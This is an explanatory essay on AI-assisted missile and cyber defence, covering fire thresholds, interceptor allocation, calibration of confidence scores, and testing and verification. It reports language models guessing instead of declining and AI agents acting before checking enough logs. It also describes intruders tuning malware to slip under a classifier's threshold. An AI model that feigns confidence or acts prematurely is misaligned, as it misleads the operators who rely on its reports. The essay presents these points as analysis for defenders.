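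In missile defence, the worst false alarm kills the crew of a friendly aircraft. The most common one probably just wastes an interceptor, but that loss is greater than the purchase price because interceptors also take time to replace. Gopalaswamy and Dant describe how warships in the Red Sea shot down hundreds of Houthi drones with interceptors that cost a hundred times as much as their targets. Fortune (2026) reported that the United States fired about 150 THAAD interceptors, at about $15 million each, during the 12-day war in June 2025. It bought only a few dozen that year.

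The 2026 war with Iran used up Patriot interceptors even faster. Small Wars Journal (2026) gives an average of more than 31 a day over 39 days. At that rate, the whole pre-war stock would have run out in 75 days. Korte (2026) reported in Stars and Stripes that by the end of July the United States had fired nearly two-thirds of its interceptors and had between 759 and 827 left.

A shortage like this raises the action threshold. Suppose a battery has one interceptor left, and its commander sees a 50% chance that a missile will arrive later that is clearly an attack and threatens a target as valuable as the one at risk now. Firing now could leave the crew with nothing to fire then, so it should fire only if the present track is at least 50% likely to be an attack, even if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. With plenty of interceptors, the same crew should fire once that likelihood reaches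 about 5%.

### Is a shot in space low-risk?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in March 2026 that automated interception in space would carry little risk because "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you" (SecurityWeek, *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*).

He is right about one important case, when satellites and radars have confirmed that a warhead is coasting through space towards an American city. If the software shoots at an object that turns out to be debris, the defence loses an interceptor and nobody is hurt. If it lets the warhead through, the American Physical Society estimates that a million people could die. The threshold for firing should therefore be close to zero, apart from the need to save interceptors for other warheads.

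But Michael was describing an earlier moment. On the All-In podcast, where he made the claim, he spoke of having 90 seconds to hit a Chinese missile before it separates and releases its decoys. At that stage the defenders may not know that the rocket is an attack. A newly detected rocket could be a peaceful space launch, as Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher (2004) point out in *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles*, and some Chinese space launches carry astronauts.

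No one would have time to ask a head of government about a particular rocket either. The National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) concludes that, before the launch, a commander would already need permission to fire.

Even a correct shot can do harm on the ground. Hitting the booster usually leaves the warhead intact, and the warhead then falls short of its target. Kleppner and colleagues calculate that an interceptor protecting Alaska would have to hit a North Korean liquid-fuel missile within 227 seconds of launch. They find that the warhead might then strike Russia. Wright warns that the warhead could explode wherever it lands.

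The harm from escalation is the hardest to estimate, and the threshold depends on it more than on anything else. Suppose a mistaken shot kills three astronauts and has no other consequences, while a miss kills a million people. The threshold is then 0.0003%, so the defence should shoot at almost any rocket that might be a missile. If a mistaken shot instead has a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 100 million people, it causes a million deaths on average, the same as a miss, so the threshold is 50%. If the chance of war is 0.01%, the threshold is about 1%.

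These probabilities are invented, and nobody has good data to replace them with. Michael's two reasons, that the shot is in space and that the target is an attacker, do not help estimate them. His conclusion is sound for warheads in mid-flight, and probably for boosters once other missiles are known to be on their way, because the base rate of attacks is then high. For a single rocket rising from China in peacetime, he assumes that the rocket is an attack, which is what the software has to determine.

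### Which missile to leave

In a large raid, more tracks may pass the threshold than the battery has interceptors. The crew then has to choose which missiles not to intercept.

Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, analyses the simplest version, in which all the missiles are identical and the defence fires everything at once. He proves that the best plan spreads the interceptors as evenly as possible across the missiles. If there are fewer interceptors than missiles, the defence fires each interceptor at a different missile and ignores the rest. With 18 interceptors, each with a 90% chance of hitting, and 20 missiles, an average of 3.8 missiles get through (20 − 18 × 0.9), including the two that the defence deliberately ignores.

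Hong compares this plan with choosing targets at random, which assigns several interceptors to some missiles and none to others. An average of 8.7 missiles then get through. Batteries that cannot communicate with each other could end up with something like the random plan, so jamming their link could more than double the damage even if no interceptors were destroyed.

The plan should change when missiles are aimed at places of different value. Suppose each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting. A second interceptor sent at the same missile helps only if the first one misses, which happens 30% of the time. The defence should still send it, and leave another missile unopposed, if the first missile's target is more than 3.3 times (1/0.3) as valuable as the other's. That choice is easy between a hospital and an empty runway. For an airbase and a town, software can do the multiplication, but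 people have to set the values beforehand because they will not have time to argue about them during the raid.

The same calculation should include the probability that each track is real, because a poor classifier wastes interceptors. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) counts 44 ground-based interceptors for defending the United States. In the earlier raid of ten missiles, each with nine convincing decoys, the defence can fire at only 44 of the 100 objects, so on average it fires at 4.4 of the ten warheads. If half the shots hit, it destroys about two. If the software could rule out 60 of the decoys, the defence could fire at all 40 remaining objects and would destroy about five warheads. A few extra minutes of classification would be well worth it if they achieved this.

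### One shot or two?

Fortune's *Iran's missile barrage tests whether U.S. has enough interceptors* says the standard practice is to fire two to three interceptors per target. Particle.news' *U.S. and Israel Struggle to Replenish Air-Defense Missiles After Iran's Massed Barrage* reports that American forces used about 30 Patriots to shoot down 13 missiles at Al Udeid, an airbase in Qatar, during the June 2025 war. At $3.7 million each, the Patriots cost about $110 million.

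Defenders can save interceptors by firing one, checking whether it hit, and firing another only if it missed. *Game Theory in defence applications* (2021) calls this "shoot-look-shoot". If each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, this method destroys the missile 91% of the time (1 − 0.3 × 0.3), the same as firing two at once. It uses 1.3 interceptors on average instead of two, because the second is needed only 30% of the time. A stock of 100 interceptors would therefore last for about 77 missiles instead of 50.

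However, waiting to see whether the first interceptor hits takes time. In the Patriot-like example, if the crew fired as soon as tracking was complete, its interceptor would reach the missile about 27 seconds later. That is 11 seconds after the last chance to fire another, so a crew that wants two shots has to fire both at once.

For interceptions in space, the timing of the decision determines whether defenders can check the result of one shot before firing another. In the earlier timetable for an intercontinental missile, an interceptor takes 10 minutes to arrive and must launch by minute 19. If the first is fired at minute 4, on the first judgement of the threat, it arrives at minute 14, which leaves 5 minutes to check the result and fire again. If it is fired at minute 10, after radar confirmation, it arrives at minute 20, a minute after the deadline for launching a second.

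A crew that waits for better evidence may end up using more interceptors. If it fires early, it uses one interceptor on a harmless object and an average of 1.3 on a real warhead. If it waits for the radar, it uses none and two, respectively. If wasted interceptors are the only harm from a mistake, firing early is better on average when the probability of attack at minute 4 is above about 59%.

This assumes that the defence can tell whether its first shot worked. If it mistakes a surviving missile for a destroyed one 10% of the time, 11% of missiles get through instead of 9%. But the 91% success rate for firing two interceptors at once is also optimistic, because it holds only if the two shots fail independently. Two interceptors guided by the same wrong track, or sent at the same decoy, will fail together. If the crew checks the result of the first shot before firing the second, it has a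 chance to notice the error.

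## Can the system's stated confidence be trusted during an attack?

An action threshold is useful only if the software's probabilities are accurate. If a false alarm would do 20 times as much harm as a miss, a crew should fire only when the probability of an attack is above 95.2%. Suppose the software gives a track a 99% probability of being an attack, and the crew fires. If only 90% of the tracks scored at 99% are really attacks, the crew should have held fire. At that score, ten in every 100 shots will be at harmless objects, rather than the one the crew expected.

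### Checking the numbers

Testers check calibration by running the software on cases where they already know the answer. They group the cases by stated confidence and count how many in each group were attacks. The table shows this for 1,000 invented alerts.

| Stated probability of attack | Alerts | Real attacks | Actual share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 66 | 11% | 1 point |
| 50% | 250 | 120 | 48% | 2 points |
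| 70% | 130 | 91 | 70% | 0 |
| 99% | 20 | 18 | 90% | 9 points |

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability along the bottom and the actual share of attacks up the side. If the software is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Here the 99% point falls below it, so the software is overconfident.

The expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the cases: 0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.13 × 0 + 0.02 × 9, or about 1.3 percentage points. The average is low even though the 99% group, the only one that would lead this crew to fire, is off by 9 points. That group adds less than 0.2 points to the average because it contains only 20 of the 1,000 alerts.

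A commander should therefore ask for the system's error at confidence levels above the action threshold, and how many cases that figure is based on. Twenty cases are too few, because software that is right only 90% of the time at those levels would still get all 20 right about one time in eight.

The result also depends on how testers group the alerts. If they put everything above 60% into one group, the 9-point gap shrinks to about 1 point, because the 130 well-judged alerts are averaged with the other 20. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, therefore relies mainly on proper scoring rules and treats the expected calibration error as a secondary check.

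A proper scoring rule grades predictions so that the software gets its best average score by stating the true probability. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an attack as 1 and a harmless event as 0. It penalises software that is calibrated but can't tell attacks from harmless events. In the table, 29.5% of the alerts are attacks, so software that gave every alert a probability of 29.5% would have a calibration error of zero, but its Brier score would be 0.21, worse than the 0.15 for the software in the table.

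Log loss, another proper scoring rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the software gave to what happened. It penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. For a group in which 90% of cases are attacks, stating 99% instead of 90% makes the Brier score 9% worse and the log loss 44% worse.

Even a proper score can fail to show how reliable a model is at the confidence level where a crew would act. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranks "decision models", which quickly give a probability for each of a fixed set of options. Its score combines accuracy with the Brier score and, according to the company, equals the average payoff over every possible threshold for acting. In a test on business documents, a model called Clef got everything right on 36% of documents and Celeris-1.1 Decision on 24%, but their scores tied because Celeris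 was better calibrated. A missile crew would use a single threshold, such as 95%, and the tie doesn't show which model would be safer at that threshold.

### Four corrections

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct overconfidence. A classifier computes a raw score for each label, then converts the scores to probabilities. Before the conversion, engineers divide all the scores by one number, the temperature, which they choose to give the best fit on labelled cases kept out of training. With two labels, this divides the logarithm of the odds by the temperature. A temperature of 2.1 turns 99% into 90%, which would correct the last row of the table, but it also turns 70% into 60%, and the 70% row was already right. The method guarantees only the best fit that one number can achieve on the held-out cases, and it assumes the software will be overconfident in the same way on future cases.

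An ensemble averages the probabilities from several models trained separately, usually from different random starting points. If five models put a track at 99%, 99%, 98%, 60% and 40%, the average is 79%, and the disagreement is a further reason for caution. But the method depends on the models making different mistakes, and five models trained on the same simulated missiles may all make the same ones.

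Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a list of labels that is guaranteed to include the true one with a chosen probability. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) sets out the procedure. Suppose engineers have 99 labelled tracks that were held back from training, and want the list to include the true label 90% of the time. They score each track by how badly the true label fits the model's output, for instance as 1 minus the probability the model gave that label. They sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the limit, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. For a new track, the software lists every label that scores no higher than the limit. A list containing only "missile" is a clear answer, while a list containing "missile" and "aircraft" means the evidence is not enough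 to choose between them.

The list will contain the truth at least 90% of the time, and at most 91% if no scores tie, however poor the model is. The proof requires the old and new tracks to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. The new track's score is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking.

The guarantee is also an average over all tracks. If 10 of 1,000 tracks are missiles, lists that are right about every harmless track and wrong about every missile are right 99% of the time. Engineers can calibrate each label separately, but they need at least 999 labelled missile tracks to get a useful 99.9% guarantee for missiles. With fewer, they can meet the guarantee only by putting "missile" on every list.

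With abstention, the software makes no recommendation when its confidence is below a cut-off, and passes the case to a person or a slower model. Engineers choose the cut-off so that the answers above it are accurate enough in tests. That measured accuracy is their only assurance unless they combine abstention with a conformal method. The approach assumes that wrong answers come with low confidence and that somebody has time to take over. If the software abstains with three seconds left, the system will probably take its default action.

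### When the enemy chooses the cases

All these corrections use past cases as a guide to future ones. This is reasonable for ordinary air traffic or office software, which change slowly. But during an attack, an opponent chooses many of the cases and has a strong reason to choose ones the software will misjudge.

A decoy designer tries to copy whatever distinguishes a warhead. Suppose every decoy in the calibration data cooled faster than a warhead, so the classifier learned to rely on temperature. It would then give a decoy with a small heater a high probability of being a warhead, and testing it on past decoys would not reveal the mistake.

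Jamming changes radar measurements by burying the return in noise or creating false returns. *Reliable Narrowband Interference Detection via Backward Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a detector of radio interference that estimates its own chance of error. The estimate is reliable on average if future signals come from the same distribution as the calibration signals. That may be true of accidental interference, but an attacker can change the jamming signal at any time.

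A new type of missile has no labelled examples. The software may still recognise it if it flies much like an older type, but the test results can't show how likely that is. Peck reports that, according to the Defense Innovation Unit, the threat models in existing tools are hard to keep current.

An intruder on a network can often buy the same security product as the victim and practise against it. Suppose the product scores each file by its estimated chance of being malicious, and the company isolates a laptop when a file scores 5% or more. In testing, 40 of every 1,000 files that scored 4% were malicious. Intruders can keep altering a malicious file until its score drops to 4%. If they add 60 such files to those 1,000, more than 9% of the group is malicious, but every file still scores 4%, so the company doesn't isolate the laptops.

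### How wrong can confidence become?

Some of the best public evidence on the same problem comes from tests on satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image-recognition models on clear images and then on the same images with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur. On clear images, the models averaged 84% accuracy, with an average calibration error under 4 points. At the middle level of cloud, accuracy fell to 34%, and the calibration error was above 20 points for all but one model. Under full cloud, accuracy was 15% and calibration errors ranged from 32 to 82 points. Almost every model was overconfident.

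The standard corrections did little. Lehmann and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on 400 clear images, as a developer with no cloudy images would have to, and it could not counteract the damage from cloud. Ensembles of five models could not either. A Gaussian process, which builds uncertainty into the classifier from the start, roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Abstention, in which a model declines to answer when its confidence is low, failed because the models were confident in wrong answers.

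Buyers comparing products also can't rely on calibration tests that use only clear images, because a model's rank on those images was almost unrelated to its rank under cloud (the correlation was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Specialist training did not help, as models first trained on satellite or aerial images became more overconfident than those first trained on everyday photographs. However, motion blur did much less harm than cloud, and none of the tests involved an opponent. A good decoy could be worse than cloud because it supplies clear but misleading evidence, rather than just hiding evidence.

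The spacecraft study by Chenni and colleagues is closer to missile defence in one respect, because developers in both fields have to rely heavily on simulation. The study's software estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from a camera image. The researchers calibrated it on computer-generated images and tested it on real ones. On up to 43.5% of the real images, the software failed silently, giving a plausible set of positions that did not include the true one.

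They then used another AI model to make the computer-generated images look like the real ones, and calibrated on those. Silent failures fell to at most 3.3%. This fix needs real images to imitate, though they don't have to be labelled. Missile defenders may have recordings of an adversary's test flights, but not of decoys that the adversary is saving for a war. The fix also restored the promised reliability only for guarantees of 90% or less, which is too low for a crew with a 95.2% threshold.

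Stated confidence can remain reliable when the data changes less severely. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated language models on mathematics questions in some languages and tested them in others. Its method had a calibration error of 8 points, compared with 14 for the models' raw probabilities, although the change of language had voided its formal guarantee. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models tended to be both more accurate and better calibrated on unfamiliar data. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) recovered some of the lost reliability of conformal lists by making them longer, which for a missile crew would mean seeing "missile or aircraft" more often instead of a single answer.

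Fresh examples help most in correcting a system's stated confidence when conditions change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision models, warns that such changes usually degrade calibration faster than accuracy. It also cites a study in which 50 labelled examples from the new conditions restored most of the lost calibration. A security team might confirm 50 alerts in a day or two, but a missile battery would first have to identify 50 objects during the war itself.

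The system's stated confidence is easiest to correct when only the frequency of attacks has changed since training. Engineers multiply the stated odds by the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones. Suppose they trained a classifier on equal numbers of missiles and aircraft, and it gives a track a 99% probability of being a missile, or odds of 99 to 1. If only one in 1,000 tracks seen in service is a missile, the corrected odds are 99 to 999, a probability of about 9%. The correction is exact if missiles and aircraft look as they did in training and somebody knows the new base rate, but nobody knows that rate on the first night of a war.

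### Do language models admit ignorance?

Language models that read logs and intelligence reports may also guess when they should decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a quiz of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics that tests for this. The guessing rate, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

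| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |

The rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the rest, so it was wrong on about 5% of the whole quiz. Knowing more does not make a model more willing to decline. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the quiz. Its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was 67, which implies that it guessed on more than half of the questions it could not answer.

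The quiz is weak evidence about missile defence or cyber response. It tests a model's recall of subjects such as law, health and business, whereas an analyst's model is given the relevant logs. Radar classifiers are different software. The quiz also records whether a model answered, not what probability it would have stated. It shows that some of the most capable models of 2026 answer many questions that they should decline, so a buyer can't assume that a capable model will abstain when the logs are inconclusive, and has to test this on logs.

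Developers can train models to state their confidence more accurately. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that, after a model was trained to state calibrated confidence, most of its remaining errors came with low confidence instead of high. Security teams need this improvement because they act on the high-confidence answers.

### Early and late estimates

An early estimate can be as well calibrated as a late one, but it should usually be less extreme. In the earlier radar example, the probability of attack was 7.5% after four looks and 98% after ten, and both figures could be well calibrated. The stated confidence becomes unreliable if developers calibrate the software on complete tracks and then apply that calibration to the first few seconds, when measurements are fewer and noisier. Testers can check for this by drawing separate reliability diagrams for tracks that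 are 4, 8 and 12 seconds old.

Frequent updates also raise the chance of a serious error. If the software revises its estimate ten times and each revision has a 1% chance of being badly wrong, up to 10% of tracks will have at least one bad estimate, and one may be enough to launch an interceptor. Ordinary conformal prediction doesn't solve this problem, because successive moments on the same track depend on each other and are not exchangeable. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) handles the same problem in robot control by calibrating on whole trajectories.

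A language model's stated confidence may measure different things before and after it reasons. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the model's initial confidence that it can solve the problem from its later confidence that its particular answer is right. If a model states 60% before working through an incident and 90% afterwards, an analyst should not read the change as 30 points of new evidence against the laptop.

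Studies disagree about whether more reasoning improves calibration. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found GPT-5 better calibrated when it used about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per question than when it used none. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found small gains at first, but longer reasoning then worsened both accuracy and calibration. On questions about cancer hazards, adding any reasoning cut the score from 66.9% to 62.4%. A moderate amount of reasoning probably helps on many tasks, but both studies used older models and neither involved attacks. A similar hint comes from the 2026 quiz, where Gemini 4 Carbon's guessing rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

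Reasoning also takes time. In the tests of decision models, GPT-6 Luna scored about 3 points higher out of 100 than the fast model Drex Max v1.1, but took 11.34 seconds per task instead of 0.275. Against an intruder who might move to other machines in 27 seconds, a security team could let the fast model isolate an office laptop and have the slower one review the decision. The extra 11 seconds are most useful if the slower model fetches another log, because thinking longer about the same log adds no evidence. Acting before checking enough logs is also a mistake, which AI agents made in OpenSec, a simulation of cyber incidents.

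### What the operator should see

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people may be unable to oversee an AI system effectively unless it communicates its uncertainty. An operator with 16 seconds can't study a reliability diagram, so the display has to show these test results in a form the operator can understand at a glance.

The system should show the probability of attack next to the action threshold, and should not state that probability more precisely than the tests justify. If the developers have only 20 test cases at the top of the probability scale, the system should show "above 90%" rather than "99%".

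The operator also needs to know how old the data is. With the five-second delay that the Defense Innovation Unit would accept, a missile travelling at 2 km per second is 10 km beyond its position on the display. The display should distinguish a 97% score on a live track from a 97% score from a radar that lost the object eight seconds ago. It should also show which sensors contributed, whether the sensors are working properly and whether any appear to be jammed. In cyber defence, a laptop that has sent no alerts for ten minutes may be safe, or an intruder may have switched off its monitoring program.

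Finally, the display needs a warning for unfamiliar cases that doesn't rely on the confidence score, because the most dangerous errors are confident ones. Engineers can instead base the warning on how far a new case lies from the training cases. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* sets the threshold with conformal prediction, which controls how often familiar cases trigger the warning. It doesn't control how often unfamiliar cases fail to trigger it, because the calibration data contain only familiar cases. Operators should therefore not take the absence of a warning as proof that the confidence score is reliable. When the warning appears, the display should remove the score, which the tests no longer support, and show what the system will do if nobody responds and how many seconds are left to change it.

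## What can testing and proof show before the system is used?

A confidence score is only as reliable as the tests that produced it, and developers have to finish those tests before an attack. They can run the software many times and count its mistakes, which can show that mistakes are rare in conditions like those of the test. They can also prove mathematically that particular mistakes cannot happen. Neither method can establish how the system will perform in an attack that nobody has thought of.

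### How many clean trials?

Suppose a commander wants software that fails in fewer than 0.1% of cases. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this 3/n rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because a record of no complications can mislead when it covers few patients. After 30 operations without a death, the true death rate could still be almost 10%.

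A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. Even software with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half of what the commander will accept, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. A longer test that allows a few failures is less likely to reject such software. About 7,700 trials would typically be just enough to show that the software meets the 0.1% limit, according to the formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026).

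Engineers who test expensive equipment often settle for weaker claims. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites an argument that 14 runs may be enough to show 90% reliability with 90% confidence, although the simple calculation gives 22. A 90% success rate would be excellent for an interceptor but far too low for software that decides which aircraft are friendly. Showing a failure rate of one in a billion would take roughly three billion runs without a failure, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026). Because of numbers like these, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of software on which lives depend.

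The 3/n rule also requires the trials to be a random sample of the cases the software will face. Three thousand repeats of one scripted attack provide little more evidence than a single run. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) defines reliability as dependable performance over a stated period and under stated conditions, and notes that average accuracy on a benchmark doesn't measure it.

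Misses and false alarms need separate trials, because a test in which every target is a real missile cannot show how often the software would fire at an airliner. False alarms are easier to test, because developers can connect the software to live sensors and record what it would have done, without giving it any power to act. If new software processed 30,000 harmless infrared events from missile-warning satellites without a false alarm, testers could estimate that its false-alarm rate was below 0.01%, at least in peacetime, when nobody is jamming the sensors. Cybersecurity teams can do the same with millions of events. Real missile attacks are much rarer, so developers depend on staged tests to measure misses.

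### Twenty-one tests

Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the system that defends the United States against intercontinental missiles. Arms Control Association's *Current U.S. Missile Defense Programs at a Glance* counts 12 successful interceptions in 21 tests, and the American Physical Society counts 11 in 20. The first count gives a success rate of 57%, but with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 78%. The tests also involved several versions of the kill vehicle, the part that steers itself into the warhead, so there is even less evidence for any one version.

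Each test costs $200 million to $300 million. At that price, 3,000 tests would cost $600 billion to $900 billion, and at the past rate of 20 tests in 25 years they would take 3,750 years. The United States tests some other weapons more often, such as the Navy's Trident submarine missile, which is fired about five times a year according to the American Physical Society. Shorter-range defences also have a longer and better record. The Missile Defense Agency counted 92 hits in 112 attempts across all its programmes between 2001 and 2021. Even if all 112 had succeeded, the true failure rate could still have been 2.7%.

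The tests were also easier than an attack would be. According to the American Physical Society, planners had chosen a time for every successful interception when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. They made any decoys much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. Only two tests used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and none involved several attacking missiles at once. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* reports that in the first successful test, in 1999, data from the test range guided the interceptor close to its target.

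Scripted tests are a sensible way to check that a new part works. In December 2023, the U.S. Missile Defense Agency tested an interceptor that left its third rocket stage unlit so that it could release the kill vehicle sooner. The U.S. Navy announced a hit, which is good evidence that the new mode can work. But a failed test is expensive and public, so officials also have a reason to avoid hard tests. Admiral James Syring, then the agency's director, told senators in 2013 that the tests were controlled and scripted because of the time and money each one took.

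The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, reviews these programmes every year. Its review for fiscal 2025, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, says the homeland defence has demonstrated that it can stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The review lists no attempted interception by that system during the year. In June 2025, a new radar in Alaska tracked a realistic target, and the system simulated the rest of the engagement. DOT&E found that tests of both homeland and shorter-range defences had included too little variety in countermeasures, jamming, debris and raid size, and that the Missile Defense Agency often designed flight tests to demonstrate a specific new capability. It has warned since fiscal 2021 that adversaries develop missiles faster than the agency develops targets to imitate them.

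### What a simulation can add

Simulation is the only affordable way to get thousands of trials. Engineers can feed the real fire-control computers radar signals that simulate a raid of a hundred missiles, and repeat the raid after every software change. They can also run scenarios that no live test allows. For example, safety rules prevent the United States from flying test missiles along the paths that a real attack would take, past the radars that would have to track it. Developers of cyber agents use simulated networks for similar reasons.

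A simulation contains only what its makers put into it. If the software completes 100,000 simulated engagements without a failure, testers can be confident that it fails in less than 0.003% of simulated cases. But suppose that 1% of real engagements involve a cloud of debris that the simulation leaves out, and that the software fails in half of those. The real failure rate is then at least 0.5%, more than 150 times the upper limit estimated from the tests, and another million simulated runs would not reveal the problem.

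Engineers therefore must check the simulation against live data. Before a flight test, they can use it to predict what each radar will measure and by how much the interceptor will miss, then compare the predictions with the results. A few live tests can show that a simulation is probably wrong, even though they can't establish a 0.1% failure rate. For example, if the simulation correctly predicted that 5% of interceptions would fail, the chance of three or more failures in the first ten would be only about 1%.

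This checking is incomplete in American missile defence. DOT&E reported that independent reviewers had approved more of the agency's models, but that significant gaps remained. The agency had not validated its models of interception debris, and there was no approved model of Patriot. It had also been building a digital simulation of the whole defence, but stopped funding it in fiscal 2024 and had not resumed a year later. DOT&E concluded that nobody could fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool.

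That gap matters for Golden Dome, where much of the difficulty is getting many systems to work together. Its managers held two large tests in the summer of 2026. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's deputy head, said at a conference covered by DefenseScoop that the tests were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, and to strain the test ranges by being the biggest yet. According to Aerospace America (2026), General Guetlein said that several agencies had prepared the tests from scratch in under six months. He argued that the tests had shown the sensors, weapons and command software would be effective against threats "as they are currently designed". He also called the test at White Sands, in New Mexico, a fraction of what the programme must do by 2028.

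In June the Pentagon also announced that an autonomous system had destroyed every drone and cruise missile in a test. The Debrief's *Golden Dome Advances with Deployment of New Counter-Missile Capability* (2026) noted that officials released few technical details. The most useful detail would be the number of targets. If there were ten, a perfect score is consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. The summer's tests are evidence that the new links can work, which was their stated purpose. There were too few tests to support Guetlein's broader claim about effectiveness, and the public doesn't know how difficult they were.

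### Proving what a network will do

A proof can cover every case in a chosen range, including cases no tester would think of. The best-known example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. One version stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in a fraction of the space. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five options: a weak or strong left turn, a weak or strong right turn, or no action because there is no conflict.

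*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of these networks. One concerns an aircraft almost straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and flying nearly head-on, with both aircraft travelling at about 1,000 feet per second or more. The network must not choose "no conflict" for any combination of inputs in that range. The paper proved this for all 42 networks on which the property was checked.

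Each network contains 300 units that either pass on a number or output zero. Once the on-off pattern of the units is fixed, the network is a linear formula, which a computer can check easily. But there are 2^300 patterns, far too many to examine one by one. The Reluplex program searches for an input that would break the property being checked, and rules out huge groups of patterns at once. It ends with either a proof that no such input exists or an example of one, which engineers can use to find the fault.

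The property only forbids doing nothing, so a network that always turned towards the other aircraft would satisfy it. The proof doesn't cover an aircraft 1,900 feet away, and it assumes that the sensors measure the five numbers correctly and the drone carries out the turn. Later researchers combined the networks with equations for the aircraft's motion, which allows proofs about whole encounters. Rounding can also undermine a proof. Jia and Rinard (2021) found inputs that broke a supposedly proved property of image-recognition networks, because the computer running the network rounded its numbers differently from the mathematics in the proof.

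Verification tools have become much faster since 2017. The leading programs in an annual competition that began in 2020 settle most ACAS Xu questions in seconds, and they can handle some image networks with millions of parameters. For images, they usually check that small changes to the pixels leave the label unchanged. Such a proof would help against sensor noise but not much against a decoy, which can differ from a warhead in many ways and still fool the classifier.

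The harder problem for missile defence is writing down what to prove. Engineers could state, and perhaps prove, that the software will never recommend firing at a track that is slow, climbing and sending a valid friendly code. They cannot do the same for "never mistake a decoy for a warhead", even with more powerful proof software, because nobody can list all the sensor readings that future decoys will produce.

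*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* proposes that developers prove what they can and test the rest. If a proof covers all but one case in 1,000, the unproved cases can fail 1,000 times as often without exceeding the overall limit. Meeting a one-in-a-billion target then requires about three million test runs without a failure, drawn from the unproved cases, instead of three billion drawn from all cases. This reduction depends on knowing how often unproved cases occur in real use, and an attacker who discovers which cases are unproved can make every missile attack one of them.

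### A simpler system in reserve

Tests and proofs don't cover everything, so engineers can also watch the software while it runs. A small monitoring program checks whether the main system is still within the conditions it was tested for. If it isn't, the monitor switches control to a simpler fallback that engineers understand better. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that many safety systems work this way, with a degraded mode that does less but is safe. Engineers can then use a main system that is too complicated to verify, as long as they can verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback.

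The monitor has to switch from the main classifier to the fallback while there is still time to use it. In the Patriot-like example, the last moment to fire comes 26 seconds after radar contact. If the fallback needs 4 seconds to apply its fixed rules and the crew needs 6 to approve a shot, the monitor must switch by second 16. Waiting until the classifier has definitely failed could leave too little time for the fallback.

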